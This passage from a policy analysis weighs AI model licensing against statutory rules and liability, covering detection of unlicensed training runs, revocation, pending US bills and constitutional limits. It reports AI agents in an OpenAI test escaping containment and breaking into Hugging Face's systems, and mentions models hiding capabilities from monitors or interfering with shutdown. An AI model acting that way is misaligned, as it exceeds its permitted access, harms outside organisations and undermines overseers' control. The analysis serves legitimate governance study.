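Here *H* is the harm from a catastrophe, and *d* is how much more the license reduces its probability than rules and lawsuits would. The cost of the review is *c*, the extra benefit the new model would bring each year is *v*, and the delay in years is *T*.

Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion of extra benefits a year, a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and reviewing the model costs $50 million. A three-month review then costs about $5.05 billion in total, nearly all of it from the delay, and is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance that the model causes a catastrophe by at least 1.01 percentage points. A two-week review costs about $0.82 billion and needs a reduction of only 0.16 points. The figures are invented, but they suggest that shortening the review would strengthen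 the case for licensing more than cutting the $50 million spent on it. Licensing every model would still be a mistake, because for most models the chance of a catastrophe is probably far below 0.16%, so no review could reduce it by that much.

The formula treats a catastrophe as a sum of money, although one that killed most of humanity would have no meaningful price. On the other side, it leaves out permanent losses that a delay could cause, such as the death of a patient whom an AI-designed medicine would have saved.

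### Power over the applicants

The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies out of political favor. It sees a special danger of retaliation because people use AI to express ideas. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic are its main evidence that officials can use vague powers suddenly and without a public standard.

Officials also have discretion under statutory rules, since an attorney general chooses which companies to sue. But a licensing official can hurt an applicant just by not acting on its application, and the applicant may find it hard to prove a political motive.

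Sexton uses the same recent history to argue for mandatory vetting. He thinks the voluntary system has led to improvised decisions in which the White House has the last word. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not remove the government's power to block a model. A statute with public criteria, written reasons, deadlines and quick appeals could give companies more protection than they have now. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that due process would require the government to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

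A badly written statute could be worse than the present arrangement because it would give officials a clear legal basis for blocking every new model. The June controls, by contrast, rested on a doubtful reading of export law that a court might have rejected.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed an attack on its systems from July 11 to 13. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which it was testing, had probably carried out the attack (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). According to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute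 announced serious containment failures of their own around the same time.

OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks without a regulator's order. In September, Senator Hawley, who had proposed a licensing law three years earlier, opened an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the AI industry, but Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

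| Legal tool | Before the break-in | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment license | No control over an internal test | Refuse or restrict a later release |
| Development license | Require secure testing and live monitoring | Suspend further training and tests |
| Incident-reporting rule | Warn OpenAI about earlier failures elsewhere | Alert officials and other developers |
| Damages claim | Give OpenAI a financial reason to take care | Compensate Hugging Face |

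A license that applied only to public release would not have covered the test. It could have affected the test indirectly if OpenAI had expected carelessness to count against a later application, as in the variant Smith describes.

A development license could have covered the test if its conditions applied to testing as well as training. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer must prove that every place where it uses the model is secure. An outside inspector might have noticed that the agents could reach the internet, but might also have accepted OpenAI's belief that they could not. Requiring continuous monitoring of agents looks more promising. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended, so live monitoring might have let it stop them much earlier. The regulator could then have suspended the work until OpenAI fixed the problem, instead of relying on the company to pause voluntarily.

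California's incident-reporting rule, part of SB 53, was in force in July but probably did not apply, because no one has reported a death or injury and the law excludes deception during tests. A broader rule with New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 23. Hugging Face had announced the attack by then, so officials would mainly have learned who was responsible.

Reports from other companies might have helped more. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If OpenAI had heard about those failures in the spring, it could have checked its own tests, much as the Three Mile Island operators could have learned from Davis-Besse. But a reporting deadline usually starts when the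 developer discovers the incident, so a reporting rule would have helped only if it had also required developers to look for such failures.

Hugging Face would have a simpler negligence claim than the retired teacher. It knows whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's own report supports this. It would still have to prove carelessness, and the limits on claims for purely financial losses might apply. The damages would cover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which OpenAI could easily pay. If OpenAI's annual revenue is $20 billion, a $10 million award would equal less than five hours of revenue.

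Negligence law already applied in July, and the prospect of a lawsuit did not prevent the attack. We can't tell from one failure how many other failures the fear of lawsuits has prevented. But ordinary damages would cover only what Hugging Face lost, even if the same failure could have done far more harm to a hospital or a power company. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would account for that potential harm, if a court could estimate how much worse the attack might have been.

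## Can a license be enforced, and what does revoking it achieve?

If Larkfield trains its model without applying for a license, the regulator has to find the training run before it can stop the run or punish anyone.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in *Certified Safe*, is hard to hide. Assume that Larkfield's chips can do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40% of that speed in practice. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it needs

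10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

The chips cost nearly $1 billion, assuming $30,000 each. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

A slower run is less conspicuous. Over a full year, Larkfield would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. At ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a year-long run would take about 800 chips and just over 1 megawatt, which is ordinary for a data center. With a lower threshold, the regulator therefore has more developers to watch, and each is harder to spot.

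### Where an unlicensed run would show up

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought thousands of AI chips | Smuggling, resale and chips bought earlier | Export controls, aimed at foreign buyers |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is renting a large cluster | Companies that own their chips; runs split among providers | A 2024 federal proposal appears never to have taken effect |
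| Data-center reports | Where large clusters are and who owns them | What the chips are computing | Not federally, since President Trump revoked Biden's order |
| Power use | A large, steady load | Whether the load is training; on-site generators | The EU collects energy data; a US bill is pending |
| Audits | Training records inside a known developer | Developers nobody has identified | Illinois from 2028; EU officials can already evaluate models |
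| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | A small or loyal team | California since January 2026 |

Chip sales give the earliest warning of an unlicensed run. A few companies design nearly all the chips suited to frontier training, so a regulator would have few sellers to question. Resale is the weak point. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four runs like Larkfield's at once, if a single buyer could collect them all. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects that Congress may restrict chip exports further before its session ends, but export limits would not help anyone find an unlicensed run in Texas.

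Larkfield could also rent its chips. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, and a cloud company can hardly overlook a customer that large. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models useful for cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended. The rule would not have covered American developers such as Larkfield, and a foreign developer could have tried to rent through a convincing American front company.

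A power company can see a large load but not its purpose, since chips that answer customers' questions also run day and night. Training does have a recognizable pattern, because thousands of chips work and pause together, which makes the load swing. But a monthly bill doesn't show the swings, and operators often smooth them out to protect their equipment. A data center with its own gas turbines may draw very little power from the grid. The EU has required data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use since 2024, and Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require similar disclosures in the United States. Both measures are about the environment and don't require operators to report what their chips compute.

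Auditors can read training logs only at companies that have an auditor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending US House bill, would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department, which would publish the list, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. The list would be most useful alongside chip records, because an inspector would have a good reason to visit a company that had bought 32,000 chips but was missing from the list.

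Employees may know what a company is hiding from its auditor. California's SB 53 protects the developer's own staff who work on the risk of critical incidents, so a technician at a cloud company would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The June 2026 draft that preceded the federal FRONTIER Act barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such section. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would require whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

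Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If four signals each had a 30% chance of exposing an unlicensed run, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one exposed it would be

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

In practice the signals are not independent, because a company that owns its chips, building and generators avoids both the cloud checks and detection through the power company.

Violations are probably more likely to come from well-known companies than from secret laboratories, because frontier developers need investors and customers and usually want publicity. A well-known company might train a larger model than it declared or skip a required test. Chip and power records would reveal little in that case, because running huge clusters is normal for such a company. The regulator would depend mostly on audits and whistleblowers.

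### From a warning to revocation

Suppose instead that Larkfield has a license that requires it to monitor its model for misuse, and an inspector finds that the monitoring was off for a week. The regulator could respond with increasing severity:

- a written warning
- an order to fix the fault by a certain date
- a fine
- a restriction, such as a ban on new customers or on the model's hacking tools
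- a suspension until Larkfield proves that the monitoring works
- revocation of the license

Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges against anyone who carried on without a license, if the licensing law made that a crime.

The pending bills address restrictions that stop short of a full shutdown. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules on the technical ability to shut a model down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access. Officials could then, for example, block a model's hacking abilities while hospitals kept using it to write patient notes.

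Daily fines would back up such orders, up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so it could in principle keep selling and pay the fine. To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act lets a court order the company to comply, and people who willfully violate an order face up to ten years in prison.

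### Why regulators rarely take the last step

In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. The bank and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion, and a federal regulator barred its US banks from growing, but the banks kept their charters. Closing them would have disrupted about ten million American customers without punishing the managers responsible much more.

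A large AI developer might be even harder to close. Other companies build products on its models, and their customers may not know which model they depend on. If a regulator revoked the developer's license, a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's fraud checks might stop working within an hour. People would see that damage and know to blame the regulator, while the catastrophe the revocation had prevented would remain hypothetical.

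The most severe penalty may not be the best deterrent, because companies can also judge how unlikely a regulator is to use it. A regulator therefore needs penalties it is willing to use. As an invented example, suppose Larkfield can save $100 million by neglecting a safeguard. Revocation would cost it $10 billion, but it sees only a 0.5% chance of that, so the expected loss is $50 million and neglecting the safeguard pays. A one-month ban on new customers would cost Larkfield only $500 million, but if it sees a 40% chance of a ban, the expected loss is $200 million and it keeps the safeguard.

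Drug regulators mostly use milder measures than withdrawal. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 on 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, companies or the agency withdrew three of them (1.4%) for safety reasons. The same medicines received 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US label, and the FDA issued 59 safety communications about them. A contested withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial failed to show that it worked. The approval lasted until April 2023.

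Bank regulators shut banks more often, but usually because the banks have run out of money. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 insured US banks failed, out of about 8,500 at the start. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation typically sells a failed bank's deposits to a healthy one over a weekend, and customers can use their accounts on Monday. This makes closing a bank much easier to consider. An AI regulator could similarly require each license holder to keep an older, approved model ready as a replacement. Customers would still have a service, though of somewhat lower quality.

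The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relied on long shutdowns of power reactors. It kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed from 1979 to 1985. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the first of its two reactors did not restart until 1989. Both plants kept their licenses. The shutdowns were expensive, but customers did not lose power because other stations could supply it.

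These figures measure different things. The power to revoke a license can be useful even if it is rarely used, because some companies correct a problem or withdraw a product to avoid losing permission. Still, an AI licensing law that relied mainly on revocation would depend on a step that other regulators seldom take against a working business.

Legislators can try to overcome this reluctance by making revocation compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that assess the largest AI developers, though not the developers themselves. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's license if, for example, the assessor lost its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to do so if a model the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix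 it. Officials would still have to decide whether those circumstances existed, and they might be slow to find that an assessor had failed if only two or three had licenses.

### Notice and a second chance

Federal law usually requires an agency to warn a license holder and give it a chance to comply before beginning proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. The agency must tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify the action. The holder must then have an opportunity to show that it is following the law or to start following it. This rule, in section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, is part of the Administrative Procedure Act and applies to all kinds of federal licenses, including permits, approvals, registrations and charters.

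If the regulator found that Larkfield's monitoring had failed by accident, it would therefore have to write to the company first. Larkfield could keep its license by restoring the monitoring within the time allowed, though the regulator might still fine it for the week of monitoring it missed.

The law makes two exceptions. A company that broke the rules willfully gets no chance to correct the violation first, so Larkfield could face proceedings at once if its managers had switched off the monitoring to save money. The agency can also skip the warning when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". If Larkfield's model were helping someone make a pathogen, the agency would not have to wait for a reply to its letter. A court would probably expect specific reasons, because the main rule would have no effect if an agency relied on the public interest every time.

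The licensing statute and the Constitution's guarantee of due process determine what hearing follows, since section 558(c) does not set it out. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer's license for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a full hearing but had to give him a prompt one afterward. An AI licensing law could use the same sequence in an emergency.

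The section also keeps an old license for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on its renewal, as long as the holder applied on time. A small AI company could therefore keep operating if the authority in Jayapal's proposal was late in renewing the company's ten-year charter. The largest companies could not count on this, because Congress would decide their renewals, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not bind Congress.

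Congress can exempt a program from these protections, as it has done with export controls. That is one reason the Commerce Department could restrict Fable in June without giving Anthropic a chance to comply first.

### What revocation stops

The effect of losing a license depends on where the model's weights are. Suppose Larkfield has three models. It sells access to the first through its own servers, uses the second only internally, and has published the weights of the third.

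Revocation works best on the first. Larkfield can cut off every customer within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable. If a cloud company hosts the model, the order has to cover that company too. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, along with anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer get around it. It would also cover modified versions of the model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without the rule on later models, Larkfield could distill the banned model into a new one and sell that instead.

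Larkfield would still have the weights, and a thief could still take them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights and operating data of a model it had shut down. That helps investigators and lets the company restore the service later, but someone must keep guarding a dangerous file. An order also cannot undo what the model has already done, such as finding a software flaw for a criminal or supplying answers that a foreign rival used for training.

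No customer would notice if Larkfield kept running the second model after losing its license. A regulator that could revoke only a deployment license would have no power to stop this internal use, and even a development license would be hard to enforce without access to the company's computers. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits, on-site inspections and checks of operating data to confirm that a company has obeyed an order. But its definitions cover only technology that a company makes available to others, so an internal model appears to fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but its section on emergency orders has no inspection procedure of its own. An independent assessor would, however, have access to records at the very largest developers.

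Stopping internal use can still prevent a lot. Larkfield would have to stop using the model to write software, run experiments or train its successor, though it would keep whatever its researchers had already learned.

The third model mostly cannot be recalled. Larkfield can take down its download page and stop publishing updates, and officials can ask websites and cloud companies to remove their copies. But an order under the FRONTIER Act would probably not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights last month, because he is not helping Larkfield evade anything.

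A regulator would also struggle to find a criminal running a model whose license had been revoked. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on three. Even ControlAI's compute license, which would cover clusters of about a hundred chips, would not apply to a machine that small. Revocation could still keep the model out of large commercial services, and so away from most ordinary users, but it would do much less to stop a determined criminal.

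### Who could stop a model under the pending bills

None of the four main proposals in Congress would require developers to get a license, but each would let the government stop a model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

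Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third proposal. Its text was not public in mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so this section takes the proposal's terms from a Reuters report, CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. It takes the terms of Anthropic's draft from CNA's summary of Politico's reporting, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

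| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Bill text | Bill text | Press reports | Press reports |
| Who could stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The federal government, with details undecided | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| Finding required | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a first order | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model is unsafe, with the exact standard undecided | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
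| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable on a new finding | No limit stated | Not reported | Not reported |
| Court review | D.C. district court, after a final order; constitutional claims at any time | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | The company could challenge the decision in federal court | The judge decides before the model is stopped |

The two House bills would apply at different times. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before anyone was hurt, but only if the danger was catastrophic, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened already. The incident can be fairly small. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would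 be enough if the developer or operator had not intended the model's conduct. It would also be enough for a model to hide a capability from its monitors or interfere with an attempt to shut it down, even if it harmed no one.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why these definitions matter. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked. A lawyer could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. A loss of control would have to be reported even if it did no harm, but an emergency order would depend on whether the Secretary thought the same agents could soon cause a catastrophe.

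The FRONTIER Act gives companies more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June, though less than it first seems. Suppose the Secretary wants to serve Larkfield with a provisional order. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Once served, Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, he has to show Larkfield the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order, but he can appoint the hearing officer.

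Larkfield cannot ask a court to review the evidence until the Secretary issues a final order. The provisional order could therefore last 45 days and lapse without any judge considering whether the danger was real. An order that stopped all sales for that long would cost a company with $2 billion in annual revenue about $250 million. Fable was unavailable for only 18 days, so a similar episode could end before a court could review the evidence. The bill does prevent the Secretary from reissuing a lapsed provisional order on the same facts.

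The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court sooner but gives it less certainty about when an order will end. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if he doesn't answer within five days. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no time limit on an order, so a shutdown could continue until the Secretary lifted it or the court intervened.

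The FRONTIER Act would provide the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter sent for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. An official could try to avoid this restriction by giving a different main reason, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic's draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model.

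Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), another Reuters report. These powers would help officials detect problems as well as stop a model, because officials would not have to rely on the company's own tests. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

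Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to stop a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge before acting. That would protect companies from a repeat of June, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

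The extra step matters most for open weights. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger, and the department would then need time to prepare its case. If the model is only on the developer's servers, a few days' delay means a few more days of exposure. If the developer published the weights in that time, the judge could order it to stop distributing them, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

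## Would a licensing regime last?

Even an enforceable licensing system can stop protecting the public. Politicians can repeal it or cut its funding, judges can strike it down, and the technology can spread to places the system doesn't cover. Statutory rules and the court decisions that define liability face the same threats to different degrees.

| Threat | License | Statutory rule | Case law on liability |
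|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | The agency can decay while its statute survives | Officials can decline to enforce it | No president can revoke it, but a legislature can override it |
| Courts | Exposed, because it blocks a release in advance | Exposed where it forces companies to publish information | Less exposed, though free speech can be a defense |
| Spread | Loses its hold once someone abroad publishes an equivalent model | The same | Can still reach companies and users inside the country |

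### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their training, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Critics argued that the act was meant to increase production, not to restrict it. Nobody tested that argument in court before the order was revoked, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an earlier version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

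LawAI concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. In theory, a president could use the same act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI thinks such an aggressive use is unlikely.

The federal controls of summer 2026 also depend on the executive branch, so a later president could drop them just as quickly. The group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the unpublished framework that replaced those controls, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

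A statute is harder to undo, but legislators can still delay it. The EU's Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for many "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, were due to begin. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates for frontier models' duties did not change.

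### Overriding the states

Congress can also override state laws through preemption. The Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that supporters twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated bills, then planned to add it to a package on children's online safety.

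The administration has also tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

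A state may weaken a law that is being challenged before a court rules on it. In May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled against the original law, though the suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

Delay in Congress probably helps states keep their AI laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, told a panel in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Representative Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Representative Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary negligence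 law looks safer from preemption than state AI statutes, since the July version of the bill already preserved generally applicable law.

### The votes after November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed a licensing law, an override would take two-thirds of both houses. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

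Some Democrats would defect, because the party disagrees about licensing, company charters, liability and taxes. According to National Law Review, hearings and narrower measures are more likely than a comprehensive law before the 2028 elections, unless a major AI incident changes the politics. One of the new liability proposals, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a bill, or on preemption.

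The same obstacles would protect a licensing law after it passed. A later majority would need 60 senators and a president willing to sign to repeal it. Opponents who lacked that support would have to weaken the agency instead.

### How an agency can decay while its statute survives

A regulator can be weakened quickly even while the law that created it stays in force, as happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. In February, its acting director ordered staff to stop supervising financial companies. In July, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half in a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

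Empty seats can have a similar effect. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to issue final decisions from January 2017 to March 2022, and nearly 3,800 cases piled up. If an AI licensing commission lost its quorum, no developer could get a new license, so the industry would press the president to fill the seats. If the commission only enforced a statutory rule, companies could carry on without it and would have no reason to press for appointments.

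Licensing therefore gives companies a reason to want a working agency, but one that approves applications quickly. Gradual capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, can follow without any change in the law. The Commerce Department's chip export licenses are a possible example. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

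None of the chips had shipped by then, and the fact that lobbying came before a decision doesn't prove that it caused the decision. But the license requirement stayed in place throughout, and only the government's willingness to grant licenses changed.

### Is a license a restraint on speech?

Opponents of licensing can argue that a developer should not need permission to publish computer code or AI-generated text, because both are speech and the requirement would be a prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government measure that blocks speech before it happens, and American courts presume that most are unconstitutional.

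The closest parallel is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. A federal judge held in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend this to machine-readable object code. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, and the dispute ended without a binding precedent.

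Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. A critic could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its weights can't be separated from its expression.

Whether AI output is protected speech is just as contested. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that words strung together are speech, and that the law protects speech because it is powerful. The legal scholar Peter Salib would give AI output the weaker protection that applies to tools such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that people also use AI for work that expresses nothing, such as designing proteins. The Supreme Court had not settled the question when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025,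 and they advise legislators to plan for strong protection.

A licensing law could survive even then. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if the law has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last safeguard conflicts with much of the case for licensing, which is that the developer must prove its model is safe. A legislature might address this by requiring the developer to supply the test results and the agency to prove from them that the model is too dangerous. The agency would still get the evidence, but licensing would lose some of its benefit because the agency would have to approve a model when the results were inconclusive.

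The law doesn't need the safeguards if a court considers it neutral about content. A test of whether a model can break out of its computer system looks fairly neutral, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen depends on what the model writes. A court might apply strict scrutiny to the pathogen test, which would require a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. But judges may find the danger of an AI system escaping human control too speculative. A test of a model's political opinions, like China's, would almost certainly fail.

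Disclosure rules raise First Amendment problems too, because the amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate scrutiny that the trial judge applied would give companies a stronger basis for suing than the lenient test California wants. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test case.

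The First Amendment also limits how officials can use a license. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and had violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Another court may disagree. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already refused to suspend the Pentagon's action while a separate case continued, deferring to military decisions during a conflict with Iran, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. An official who refused a license on national security grounds might receive similar deference.

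### What Congress would have to spell out

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to base an AI licensing system on an old statute would probably lose in court for the same reason.

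Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that experts can deal with "new and big problems." Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine could constrain even an agency that Congress had created to regulate AI.

The second change came in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year practice in which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, even when the ambiguity is technical. Suppose a statute required licenses for "frontier models" without defining them, and the agency decided that a small biology model was one. A court would now ask whether that was the best reading of the statute, rather than whether it was a reasonable one.

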